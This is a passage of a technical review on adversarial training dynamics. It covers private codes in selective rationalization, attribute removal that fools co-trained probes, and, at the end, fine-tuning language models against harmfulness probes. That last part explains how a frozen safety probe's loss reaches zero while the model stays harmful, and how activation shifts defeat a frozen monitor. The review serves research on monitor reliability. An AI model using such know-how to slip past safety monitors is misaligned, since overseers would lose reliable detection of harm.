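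In the most extreme case, Jethani and colleagues trained L2X, a well-known method of this type, on MNIST and let the generator keep only one of each image's 784 pixels. The predictor identified 96.0% of the digits, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole image. One pixel's brightness carries very little information about a digit, so the information must have come from the pixel's position. A separate predictor that had never trained on the generator's selections got only 11.4% right, about the same as guessing.

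Jethani and colleagues also prove that this is optimal under the joint loss. They assume that the input fully determines the label, that there are K classes and D features with K ≤ D, and that each extra selected feature raises the penalty. Under these assumptions, the best solution selects at most one feature from any input.

The proof is based on counting the masks that select at most one feature. With D features there are D + 1 of them, one for each feature plus the empty mask. For MNIST that makes 785 masks for ten digits, so each digit can have its own. The generator takes the whole image as input, identifies the digit and outputs that digit's mask, and the predictor maps the mask back to the digit. The prediction error is then as low as it can be, so any solution that selects more features has a larger penalty without a lower error.

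The same argument can be made in bits, since naming one of ten digits takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits and the position of one pixel among 784 can carry about 9.6. There are 306,936 possible pairs of pixels. A second lemma uses this spare capacity to encode uncertain labels, so that each mask represents a list of class probabilities instead of a single class.

The lemma describes the best solution for networks of unlimited power, and training may not find it. In the MNIST experiment, one jointly trained explainer selected few or no pixels for the digits 1 and 7 but more for others, and another selected mostly the same pixels for every digit.

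A code can also hide a single feature while the rest of the rationale is sensible. In Jethani and colleagues' example, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, determines which scan best predicts whether a patient with chest pain will die. Cardiac imaging matters most if the result is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if it is normal. The generator can select the right scan for each patient and leave out the troponin result, because the choice of scan reveals it to the predictor. A doctor would then see relevant evidence but not learn that the prediction depended on troponin. In three synthetic datasets, a deciding feature of this kind mattered for every example, but the jointly trained explainers selected it for only 24% to 62% of them.

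### Interlocking

A private code can be the best solution to the joint loss. Training can also get stuck in a solution that is worse for both networks, which *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls interlocking. Its example is a text with two sentences, of which the first says more about the label. The generator selects one sentence, and the predictor fits itself to one. Both networks receive the same payoff, which is the loss with a minus sign:

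| | Predictor fits sentence 1 | Predictor fits sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Generator selects sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

Suppose, after a bad start, the generator selects sentence 2 and the predictor fits sentence 2, for a payoff of −2. If only the generator switches, the predictor receives a sentence it was not fitted to, and the payoff drops to −10. If only the predictor switches, the payoff drops to −20. Neither network can improve the payoff alone, so this pair is a Nash equilibrium, as is the better pair with a payoff of −1.

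The underlying cause is the shape of the loss. Let π_i be the probability that the generator selects sentence i, and let ℓ_i(θ) be the average loss on that sentence of a predictor with parameters θ. The proof takes two lines:

1. For a fixed θ, the loss L(π, θ) = Σ_i π_i ℓ_i(θ) is linear in π.
2. With the best predictor for each π, the loss is L*(π) = min_θ L(π, θ), and a minimum of linear functions is concave.

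A concave function curves downwards, like a hill, so its low points are at the ends. Here the ends are the policies that always select the same sentence. Let p be the probability of selecting sentence 1, and suppose that only the two predictors in the payoff table are available. The predictor for sentence 1 has an expected loss of 1 · p + 20 · (1 − p) = 20 − 19p, and the predictor for sentence 2 has 10 · p + 2 · (1 − p) = 2 + 8p. The lower of the two is 2 at p = 0, rises to about 7.3 at p = 2/3 and falls to 1 at p = 1. If training starts below 2/3 and moves downhill, it ends at p = 0, where the policy always selects sentence 2, the worse one. Adding a predictor that read both sentences fairly well would lower the middle of the curve, but the curve would still be concave.

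Not every concave loss creates a trap. The generator stays stuck on sentence 2 only because the predictor fitted to that sentence does worse on sentence 1, so training could escape if the predictor generalised well from one sentence to the other.

A stronger optimiser or a lucky initialisation can get the networks out of interlocking, because a solution with lower loss exists. Neither would remove a private code, and both could make one more likely, because the code may achieve the lowest possible loss.

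To test the theory, the experimenters in the 2021 paper caused interlocking on purpose. They first trained the predictor for 10, 15 or 20 passes on only the first sentence of each beer review, which usually concerns appearance. Then they trained both networks to predict the rating for aroma or palate. The first sentence contained the right evidence in at most 0.5% of the test reviews. With 20 initial passes, Lei's method still selected the first sentence in 80.5% of reviews for aroma and in all reviews for palate.

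In another test, they put a comma or a period at the start of each review, chosen to match the label 70%, 75% or 80% of the time. This clue was weaker than the real evidence, but at 80% Lei's method selected the first sentence in almost every review. It still predicted 82.0% of the palate labels correctly, because people who like one aspect of a beer tend to like the others. The improved method described next was only 1.6 points more accurate, at 83.6%, but the F1 of its explanations was 43.5, compared with 0.6 for Lei's method.

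### A2R's second predictor

The improved method, A2R (short for "attention-to-rationale"), adds a second predictor. The generator gives each sentence a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The second predictor reads all the sentences in proportion to their weights, while the original predictor reads only those with the highest weights. The generator learns from the second predictor's loss and from a penalty on disagreement between the two predictors. After training, only the original predictor is used, so the guarantee about unselected words still holds.

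The added predictor receives a little of sentence 1 even when most of the weight is on sentence 2, so it can learn to read sentence 1, and the generator can then learn to give that sentence more weight. Lei's method averages the losses of different selections, while A2R's added predictor averages the inputs before computing a loss. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* proves that A2R's kind of loss is convex, like a valley, under certain conditions on the predictor. Weights alone would make a poor explanation, because sentences with a low weight still affect the output, and the best weights may even favour the less informative sentence. The penalty on disagreement is meant to prevent this.

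After 20 passes of misleading training on aroma, A2R raised F1 from 11.0 to 46.3. On palate, it failed as badly as Lei's method and selected the first sentence in 97% of reviews. Training failed again when the experimenters set the penalty on disagreement to zero, which in theory removes interlocking altogether. They suspect the predictor's gradients had become too small to learn from, so the shape of the loss is not the only obstacle.

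In ordinary training on beer reviews, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 on aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 on palate. On appearance, where the experimenters saw no severe interlocking, it made almost no difference (72.8 and 72.9). This pattern supports their explanation.

A2R does little to prevent private codes. The weights come from a network that has read the whole text, and both predictors train with those weights, so the weights could carry a code too.

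### Making a private code costly

Yu and colleagues add a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words that the generator leaves out. If L_p is the predictor's loss and L_c the complement predictor's, the generator pays an extra penalty of

max(0, h + L_p − L_c)

The penalty is zero only when the leftover words are worse evidence than the rationale by at least a margin h. If the generator selects a comma and leaves out "pretty gross", the complement predictor does well and the penalty is high. The generator and the complement predictor are trained toward opposite objectives, much like a model and an adversarial probe.

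This brought precision on the longer reviews back up from 68% to 86% for the generator that received the predicted label, and accuracy fell by only about one point. On the short reviews, accuracy from the leftover words fell from 85.8% to 73.6%. Yu and colleagues also asked two people to guess the label from the leftover words. They guessed correctly 63.5% of the time with Lei's method and 58.0% with the new method. A score of 50% would mean that no evidence remained.

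The complement predictor works less well when a text repeats its evidence, because a short rationale cannot hold all of it. In a task that matched similar questions about the Ubuntu operating system, the leftover words were almost as useful as the rationale. The penalty also depends only on the words the generator leaves out, so it would not stop a generator from selecting all the right words and signalling the label through, say, the number of pieces in the rationale.

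Papers disagree about whether the complement predictor helps against interlocking. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, say that it does, while the interlocking paper says that earlier repairs, including this one, do not address the problem. The beer results favour the second view, since the complement predictor changed F1 by less than a point on aroma and palate, the two aspects where A2R helped.

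Chang and colleagues make the code useless by adding a second generator that can copy it. For the class "negative", one generator selects words from negative reviews, and the other selects words from positive reviews to make them look negative. A discriminator is trained to tell the two kinds of rationale apart. The first generator is trained to help the discriminator succeed, and the second to make it fail.

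In a hypothetical set of reviews, 95% of all reviews contain a comma, while "gross" appears in 20% of negative reviews and 2% of positive ones. If the first generator selects commas, the second can select them just as often, so they give the discriminator no information. If the first selects "gross", the second can do the same in only 2% of its reviews, because it can select only words that appear in the review. The first generator therefore does best by selecting words that are much more common in negative reviews. Chang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which words occur independently within each class and the generators select them independently. The proof does not cover codes that use word order or combinations of words. The method also does not prevent the generators from selecting a meaningless word that is more common in one class.

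Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, disrupt the code without adding another network. During training, they replace some words of the rationale with random words before the predictor reads it. Words common across documents are the most likely to be replaced, and the replacements are rarely words that strongly indicate a label. A comma is often replaced, so a code based on commas becomes unreliable, while a distinctive word such as "mindnumbingly" usually reaches the predictor unchanged. A code based on fairly distinctive words, such as unusual colours, would probably be disrupted less.

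Storek and colleagues found that noise improved F1 by up to 21% compared with the same kind of model without it. They also found that a powerful generator usually made rationales less convincing to people, but worked well with noise. This fits the lemma, since a generator has to be good at classifying before it has anything to encode. They tested on film reviews because BeerAdvocate had asked researchers to withdraw its dataset, although later papers still report results on it.

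### Predictors that never learn from the selections

A private code between the generator and the predictor works only if the predictor learns it. Jethani and colleagues' method, REAL-X, prevents the predictor from learning one by training it only on random selections, which keep each feature with a probability of one half. These selections are independent of the label, so they contain no code to learn. REAL-X then uses this predictor to train the generator.

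On the synthetic datasets, REAL-X selected the deciding feature every time. Two radiologists ranked four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays, some of which showed an enlarged heart. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the three jointly trained methods averaged between 2.29 and 3.57.

REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features. On one synthetic dataset, they made up 10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.3% for two of the jointly trained methods. Its predictor also has a harder task because it must handle any selection. On MNIST, a random selection keeps about 392 of the 784 pixels and almost never fewer than 300, so the predictor is almost never trained on rationales of a few pixels.

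Brinner and Zarrieß instead train the classifier on the full text. A single network outputs a label and, for each class, a weight for every word. To train the weights, they blend low-weight words towards an empty placeholder, run the altered text through the same network and check that it still predicts the class. They also check that the opposite blend, which removes the important words, makes the class unlikely. These checks update only the word weights from the first pass, and the network is never trained to classify altered texts.

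This removes the incentive for a private code, but it also loses the original guarantee. The classifier now reads every word, so the rationale is an estimate of what mattered, like a saliency map. Jethani and colleagues warn that a model trained on full inputs may respond unpredictably to masked ones, and the same risk applies here. The label and the weights also come from the same network, so training the weights can still change how the network classifies.

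### Correlations that the generator creates

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a private code can arise by accident, even if the generator is not already good at the task and even in clean data where the meaningless words have no connection with the label.

For example, suppose that every review contains both commas and periods. Early in training, the generator happens to select a period from 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones, and a comma from the rest. A period in the full text still doesn't help predict the label, but if the classes are equally common, a review with a period as its rationale now has a 60% chance of being positive. The predictor learns this, and the generator can then lower the loss by selecting periods from positive reviews more often. These changes reinforce each other until the selected punctuation mark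 fully encodes the label. Removing misleading correlations from the dataset beforehand would not prevent this, because the generator creates the correlation itself.

Liu and colleagues report a rationale of this kind from Lei's method. The model correctly classified a review as positive about the beer's appearance, and the rationale was a single period. They say they picked the example for effect.

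In a more systematic test, they trained a generator only to keep about 10% of each review, with no reward for accurate predictions, so its selections were effectively random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full texts got only about 58% of the same fragments right, which suggests that they contained little real sentiment. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised accidental patterns. The test shows how easily a predictor picks up meaningless patterns, but it doesn't measure how often a generator then reinforces them.

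Liu and colleagues look for such patterns in a trained pair by adding another generator, which selects words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If a period means "positive" to the predictor, this generator can select a period from a negative review. It succeeded very often against Lei's method. Some of these successes may reflect real opinions, because a review can praise a beer's aroma and criticise its taste.

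The repair trains the predictor to answer 50/50 on whatever the added generator selects. This lowered the success rate to around 50% and improved F1 for Lei's method in all nine tests on beer reviews, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. On hotel reviews about service, F1 rose from 33.5 to 47.1 while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%, which again shows that accuracy is a poor measure of rationale quality. The text experiments used a single random seed, so the smaller gains may be noise.

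Penalising the predictor could do harm when the added generator finds real evidence, such as a negative phrase in a positive review. Liu and colleagues answer that positive phrases are more common in positive reviews, and show that the predictor should therefore still give a positive phrase at least a 75% chance of meaning "positive", so the penalty lowers the predictor's confidence without reversing its judgement.

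### Rationales with pretrained language models

Most of these experiments used small recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, found that BERT, a pretrained language model, produced worse rationales than recurrent networks, even though it understands text much better. They compared BERT with one-layer and three-layer recurrent networks (GRUs) in four rationalization methods, using reviews of aroma. The table gives the F1 scores.

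| Method | GRU, one layer | GRU, three layers | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP (Lei's method) | 41.8 | 44.9 | 32.0 |
| INVRAT | 44.1 | 45.0 | 33.2 |
| FR | 50.2 | 53.7 | 39.5 |
| G-RAT | 52.9 | 56.5 | 38.4 |

A deeper recurrent network improved every method, but BERT made them all worse by about ten points or more. FR and G-RAT are meant to fix bad rationales, so their fixes did not carry over to the larger model.

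Yuan and colleagues also counted how often Lei's method with BERT predicted correctly from a nearly meaningless rationale. In 48% of test reviews, the prediction was right even though the rationale contained at most a fifth of the words that people had marked, and at least 30% of it was punctuation or small words such as "of" and "the". The 30% threshold is lenient because ordinary English prose easily reaches it. With a threshold of 50%, the figure was 12%.

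They trace the problem to the way BERT represents words. Each layer mixes information from the whole sentence into each word's vector, and by the last layer the vectors in a sentence have become very similar. Yuan and colleagues added up the variance of the vectors in each dimension and found far less variation in the final layer than in earlier ones. A generator that works from the final layer therefore has trouble telling an important word from a comma, while the predictor is powerful enough to find a pattern in whatever it receives. BERT also picked up more of the correlation between aspects. When trained to judge appearance, it predicted the ratings for aroma and palate better than an equally accurate recurrent network did.

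The PLMR method divides BERT into two parts. The first seven of its twelve layers, where the words' vectors still differ from one another, act as the generator, and the remaining five act as the predictor. Two of the generator's layers discard irrelevant words to stop them mixing with the others. The training objective also includes a term that compares the predictor's loss on the rationale with its loss on the full text.

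PLMR reached an F1 of 64.0 on aroma, compared with 49.1 for the best earlier method that used BERT. Without the comparison with the full text, it still reached 59.5, so most of the gain came from the changes to the generator. PLMR also beat the best methods that used recurrent networks, by about three to six points when the rationale was 10% of the text.

These results support the diagnosis that similar vectors make selection harder, but they do not rule out a private code. F1 measures overlap with the words that people marked, and a predictor can receive the right words without using their meaning. Dividing one network in two also creates a new risk. If the predictor works from vectors in BERT's middle layers, words outside the rationale can still influence its answer, because each vector already contains information about neighbouring words.

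## Representations trained against a probe that keeps learning

Adversarial removal uses the adversarial loop, with a probe as the discriminator, to erase an attribute such as the gender or race of a text's author from a model's representations. A new probe trained on the finished model can often still predict the attribute, even when the original probe's accuracy has fallen to the level of guessing.

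### Why researchers wanted to remove attributes

A bank that leaves gender out of its data may still train a model that depends on it, because other inputs, such as the wording of an application, can reveal gender. Fairness researchers therefore tried to remove gender from the representation, the list of activations from which the model computes its answer. If that list has the same distribution for men and women, so does every prediction computed from it, and the model approves the same share of both groups, which researchers call demographic parity.

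Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that when an outcome is more common in one group than the other, parity forces the two groups' error rates to add up to at least that difference. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other have a disease, the error rates under parity add up to at least 20 percentage points. On an income dataset, removing the attribute cut the gap in positive predictions from 0.40 to 0.04, but the gap in error rates grew from 0.28 to 0.40 and the AUC of the main prediction fell from 0.89 to 0.79. Parikh and colleagues also found that most well-known removal methods leave much of the attribute in place.

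### The objective

The model has an encoder h, which turns an input x into a representation, and a classifier c, which predicts the task label y from it. The adversary a is a probe that predicts the attribute z from the same representation. Training pursues two goals:

adversary: min over a of L(a(h(x)), z)

model: min over h and c of L(c(h(x)), y) − λ · L(a(h(x)), z)

The model's loss therefore falls when the adversary's loss rises. Researchers can alternate between the two goals or put a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. This layer passes activations through unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, so a single pass can update all three parts.

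### An adversary at 49% and a fresh probe at 56%

*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested the method on tweets, using gradient reversal and a small recurrent network as the encoder. The classifier predicted either whether a tweet mentioned another user or the tweet's sentiment, which was inferred from emojis that were then hidden from the model. The attributes to be removed were the tweet author's race, gender and age group. The race labels came from an earlier method that used location and wording, so they partly reflect dialect. Each dataset had at least 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for evaluation, balanced so that guessing gives 50% accuracy.

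In the experiment on sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy dropped and then fluctuated around 50%. After 50 passes through the data, it was 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary on the same tweets, and this probe reached 56.0%.

The table compares fresh probes on models trained without and with the adversary.

| Task and attribute | Fresh probe, no adversary | Fresh probe, with adversary | Task accuracy |
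|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

The co-trained adversary scored close to 50% in all four cases, about the same as guessing. Adversarial training reduced the fresh probe's advantage over guessing by between about 16% and 59%, so it removed only some of the information. Someone looking only at the adversary's score would have concluded that it had removed all of it.

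Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the attribute was readable only in tweets that had not been used for training. They fitted fresh probes on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the remaining 10%. The probes reached 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy, so the attribute was readable in the training tweets too. Rare words may be part of the reason. Tweets that ten fresh probes classified consistently contained rarer words than tweets on which the probes split evenly, and training adjusts how the encoder handles a rare word only a few times.

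Stronger adversaries helped in some cases. Enlarging the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 never helped on sentiment and race, but it lowered the fresh probe's accuracy on gender from 58.5% to 55.4%. Using five adversaries at once lowered the probe's accuracy to 54.8% on race and 54.1% on gender. With ten, the model could not learn its task. When Elazar and Goldberg made race correlate with sentiment, larger adversaries raised the fresh probe's accuracy to between 64% and 69%, from 61% with the standard adversary.

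### What the fresh probes had found

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues questioned the size of this leakage in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They repeated the experiments on gender and age, then applied the fresh probes to other collections of text. Accuracy mostly fell to near 50%. On tweets by 100 new authors, for example, the gender probe scored 52.6%, not significantly better than guessing. The probes had apparently learned patterns peculiar to the original sample. Probes on models trained without an adversary generalised just as badly, so the drop is weak evidence about whether the adversary worked.

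Barrett and colleagues did not retest race. Elazar and Goldberg had applied their race probe to 166,000 new tweets from the same collection, where it scored 59.7%, higher than before.

The criticism matters for fairness, since a pattern found in only one sample would not bias decisions about other people. It matters less for judging whether a co-trained adversary's score is reliable, because the adversary had the same architecture as the fresh probe and trained on the same tweets. It could have learned the same patterns, but its score did not reflect them.

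Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found that information about sensitive attributes remained after adversarial training on most of seven datasets of images, text and medical records. On Yelp reviews, a newly trained network identified a review's author 27.3% of the time after adversarial training, compared with 33.1% without it and 15.9% for always guessing the most common author. An earlier study had reported much less leakage, but it tested for leakage with logistic regression, which is weaker than the adversary. Increasing the adversary's weight did not solve the problem, and on Yelp and a set of face photographs it made the attribute easier to recover.

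The same pattern appears in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026). The network predicts a mouse's age from its gene activity, while an adversary predicts the mouse's sex, the tissue, the measuring platform and the study the sample came from. In each training step, Paul and colleagues update the adversary five times, then the encoder twice against it, and finally the age predictor. The adversary's loss rises and levels off, as it should if the attributes are disappearing. But logistic regression fitted afterwards still recovers considerable information about them, though usually less when the adversary has more weight.

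Here the fresh probe was simpler than the adversary, which had several layers, so the adversary is unlikely to have failed because it was too small. Paul and colleagues also chose which version of the model to keep by its error on age, so they may not have kept the version that hid the attributes best.

### A probe that lags behind

A small example shows how an adversary can score 50% while the attribute is fully readable. Suppose the attribute s is +1 or −1, and the encoder writes it into one activation as x · s. A linear probe multiplies that activation by y, so its score is xy · s, which has the right sign when xy is positive. Training lowers xy through the encoder and raises it through the probe:

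min over x, max over y of xy

At the solution, x = y = 0, the encoder writes nothing. If both sides take a gradient step of size η at the same time, the new values are

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx

Squaring and adding the two updates gives x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so each step takes the pair further from the solution, along an outward spiral. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows 2.7-fold in 100 steps. Gradient reversal in a single pass takes simultaneous steps of this kind.

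With alternating steps, the probe responds to the encoder's new value, so y′ = y + ηx′. This keeps x² + y² − ηxy constant. For small η, the pair therefore moves around a nearly circular ellipse and never reaches zero. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with η = 0.1, one lap takes about 63 steps. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) prove both results in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, and *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) confirms them for games of this type with many variables. The pair keeps cycling, unlike interlocked explainers, which get stuck in a bad solution.

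During a lap, xy is positive half the time, when the probe is right about every example, and negative half the time, when it is wrong about every example. Its average accuracy is therefore 50%. But a fresh probe could read the attribute perfectly at almost any moment by choosing the right sign for y, because x is zero only briefly. A real encoder could write the attribute in many directions, each at a different point in its lap, and the original probe's accuracy might then stay near 50% throughout.

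Refitting the probe completely before each encoder step solves the problem in this example. If y must stay between −1 and 1, the best probe sets y to the sign of x, and the encoder's loss becomes |x|. Each step then moves x toward zero by η, so with η = 0.1, x goes from 1 to 0 in ten steps. *Deep Concept Removal* (Klochkov, Ton and colleagues, 2023) notes the general principle, which follows from the envelope theorem. When the adversary is optimal, but not necessarily when it lags, the gradient computed with the adversary held fixed is also the gradient of the lowest loss that any adversary of that type could achieve.

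Gidel and colleagues suggest two other remedies, averaging and extrapolation. With alternating steps, the average of the positions over time converges to the solution. Extrapolation takes a trial step, computes the gradient there and applies it from the original position. With η = 0.1, extrapolation reduces the squared distance to the solution by about 1% per step.

Lag probably doesn't fully explain the results on tweets. Real losses have curvature that can damp the circling. Elazar and Goldberg also tried reinitialising the adversary every few passes, and training it for several passes before letting it affect the encoder. Neither worked better than their other methods. In the mouse study, five adversary updates per step were not enough, although five small steps may still leave the adversary far from its best.

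### Encoders that the adversary cannot tell apart

Even a fully refitted adversary can fail. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove this for a simplified case with the following assumptions:

- A fixed network has already separated the features for the task from the features for the concept that researchers want to remove.
- Training changes only a linear layer on top of these features, and the task classifier and the adversary that read this layer are also linear.
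- The task features alone predict the task perfectly, and the concept features alone predict the concept perfectly.
- On the examples closest to the task classifier's boundary, the concept features also help to predict the task.

Under these assumptions, there is a flawed layer that still depends on the concept but gives the adversary exactly the same accuracy as a layer that has removed it. The flawed layer also has a larger margin on the task, meaning the nearest example lies further from the boundary.

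Kumar and colleagues illustrate the theorem with profession as the task and gender as the concept, and the numbers below have the same structure. Each example has a profession feature m, whose sign gives the profession, and a gender feature g. In the hard cases, m and g are both 1 or both −1. In the easy cases, m is 3 and g is −1, or m is −3 and g is 1. The layer outputs a single number.

| Profession m | Gender g | Clean layer: m | Flawed layer: (m + g/2) / 1.118 |
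|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.34 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.34 |
| −3 | 1 | −3 | −2.24 |

Dividing by 1.118 gives both layers weights of the same length, so their margins are comparable. Both layers put the four groups in the same order, so an adversary that picks a threshold on the output gets the same best accuracy on gender from either. But the example nearest the task boundary at zero is 1.34 away with the flawed layer and 1 away with the clean one, so training for a large margin favours the flawed layer, which uses gender.

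The second part of the theorem concerns the combined loss, which includes the adversary, and needs two more assumptions. First, the task and concept labels must agree on the examples that are hard for the task. Second, the concept features must predict the task label on those examples better than they predict the concept label on the examples that are hard for the adversary. Under these assumptions, the flawed layer has the lower combined loss, so training favors it.

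Because these assumptions are restrictive, Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without them. They trained a language model to recognise contradictions between sentences while removing information about negation words, such as "nobody" and "never", which are more common in contradictions. They measured the model's reliance on negation by comparing its accuracy on examples that break this pattern with the accuracy of a model that did not use negation. Adversarial training reduced the reliance but did not remove it. On two Twitter datasets, it made no significant difference. In another test on the contradiction task, adversarial training caused a classifier that did not use negation to start using it.

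Chance accuracy is also the wrong target when the task and the concept are correlated. If the two labels agree on 80% of examples, a probe can predict the concept with 80% accuracy from the task features alone, even after the concept's own features have been perfectly removed. Kumar and colleagues add that a model may not use everything a probe can detect. The 56% in the tweet experiment shows that information about race was still present, but not that the sentiment classifier used it.

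### At chance for which readers?

Even the best possible probe of one kind can score no better than guessing on an attribute that another kind of probe detects perfectly. The textbook example is parity (XOR). Two activations, a and b, are each 0 or 1, and the attribute is present when exactly one of them is 1.

| a | b | Attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | absent |
| 1 | 1 | absent |
| 0 | 1 | present |
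| 1 | 0 | present |

If the four cases are equally common, the average activation is (0.5, 0.5) both with and without the attribute. *LEACE* (2023) proves that when the classes have equal average activations, and only then, no linear reader can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. The result covers convex losses, which include the usual loss for training probes. With a convex loss, the average loss on a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. When the average activations are equal, a linear reader gives every class the same average score, so always outputting that score would do at least as well.

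A linear probe trained in the usual way on the parity of two bits gives every input a probability of 50%. A line that cuts off one corner would classify three of the four cases correctly, but the usual training minimizes a convex loss, not accuracy, so it doesn't choose that line. A network with one hidden layer can learn to classify all four correctly.

Training against a linear probe could in principle leave an attribute in a form that linear probes cannot detect, so fitting a new linear probe would not reveal it. To reduce this risk, Parikh and colleagues test each representation with five kinds of probe, including logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks, fitted on examples kept out of the model's training. Even if all five fail to detect the attribute, that does not prove it is gone.

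### Exact removal for linear readers

For linear readers, there is an exact method that needs no adversary. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, computes the edit directly from the activations and their labels:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here x is an activation vector and μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part that is correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result makes the class averages equal, and of all the linear edits that do this, LEACE changes the activations the least. For a yes-or-no attribute, it removes at most one direction.

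This procedure cannot circle or lag. Its formula guarantees that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess on the data used to compute the edit. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a fitted linear probe with an AUC of 0.5 on that data is therefore no evidence of success. The guarantee does not necessarily hold on new data, and if the model trains further, its representations can drift and the averages can separate again. LEACE also leaves the parity example unchanged, because the averages in that example are already equal. LEACE's inventors argue that networks encode many features linearly, so linear removal may often be enough in practice.

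The attribute can also remain readable among examples with the same task label. He and colleagues prove that LEACE cannot avoid this if the attribute is correlated with the task and the edited activations still carry a linear signal for the task. The reasoning is short. Suppose a linear reader can't detect the attribute within either task class, so that the average activation is m₁ for everyone with task label 1 and m₀ for everyone with label 0. If label 1 applies to a share π₁ of people with the attribute and π₀ of people without it, the averages of these two groups differ by

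(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀)

LEACE makes this difference zero. If the attribute and the task are correlated, π₁ and π₀ differ, so m₁ must equal m₀, and a linear classifier can no longer predict the task.

He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for one. After LEACE, a probe that ignored the diagnosis predicted the tube less accurately than the diagnosis alone would have, which made the removal look successful. But among patients with the same diagnosis, probes could still detect the tube. They also built a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis. This version restored most of the accuracy a linear reader had lost on the diagnosis, while the tube was about as detectable within each diagnosis as before.

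## Fine-tuning language models through safety probes

Researchers who fine-tune language models against safety probes want the model to stop giving harmful answers, but they also want probes to keep recognising harm, because developers may need those probes later as monitors. Adversarial removal, by contrast, succeeds when no probe can find the attribute. Two sets of experiments, one on harmfulness and one on toxicity, bear most directly on whether refitting the probes makes both goals possible.

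### Three treatments of a harmfulness probe

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* starts from chat models that comply with harmful requests, either because they never learned to refuse or because researchers removed their refusals. It trains them against a probe that is frozen, retrained from its current weights, or reinitialised. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports the same comparison in more detail, using Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B without refusals.

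The table gives its results for a single linear probe, with Mistral first and Llama second in each cell. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much real help the model gives with harmful requests. Usefulness is the average score on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

| Probe during training | Harm score | Usefulness | AUC of a fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|
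| None (original model) | 0.73, 0.76 | 0.47, 0.56 | 0.88, 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61, 0.53 | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.88, 0.90 |
| Warm-retrained | 0.06, 0.22 | 0.45, 0.54 | 0.87, 0.90 |
| Reinitialised | 0.09, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.53 | 0.88, 0.90 |

The frozen probe's loss fell to zero even though these models still gave harmful answers. In every case, a newly trained probe detected harmfulness about as well as before.

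The usefulness figures partly reflect selection. From each run, the researchers picked the step with the lowest harm score among those that kept at least 95% of the original usefulness, so the table can't show how much usefulness a model loses if training goes on too long.

It is also unclear whether warm-retraining or reinitialising works better. On Llama, reinitialising gave the lower harm score with a single probe, but warm-retraining gave the lower score (0.05 against 0.22) with a more complex tool, which encodes the activations and then applies 16 linear tests to them. The warm-retrained Llama model in the table scored 0.35 in another evaluation, so differences of about 0.1 may be noise. Warm-retraining had an advantage when the researchers applied a procedure that removes refusals from ordinary chat models. The procedure changed the harm scores of the warm-retrained models by at most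 0.07, but raised those of three of the four reinitialised models by about 0.2.

A model can get a low harm score without refusing. The selected warm-retrained models explicitly refused in at most 1% of their answers. Some answers reinterpreted the request, for example by treating a question about a bomb as one about cooking. Others looked like compliance but contained nothing usable. Many, particularly from Mistral, were broken. When asked for a plan to post fake customer reviews, one trained Llama model promised a strategy and then counted to 61. The phrase "natural refusals" in the shorter study's title therefore describes only part of the behaviour. The probe loss rewards an answer for not looking harmful but doesn't specify what a good answer would be. The damage did not spread to harmless requests that only sound dangerous, of which the trained models refused at most 6%.

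### How a shift defeats a frozen probe

Suppose a probe gives harmful answers scores between 1 and 3, and harmless answers scores between −3 and −1. An alarm set to go off above 0 catches every harmful answer and raises no false alarms. Training then changes the activations so that every score falls by 4. Harmful answers now score between −3 and −1, and harmless ones between −7 and −5.

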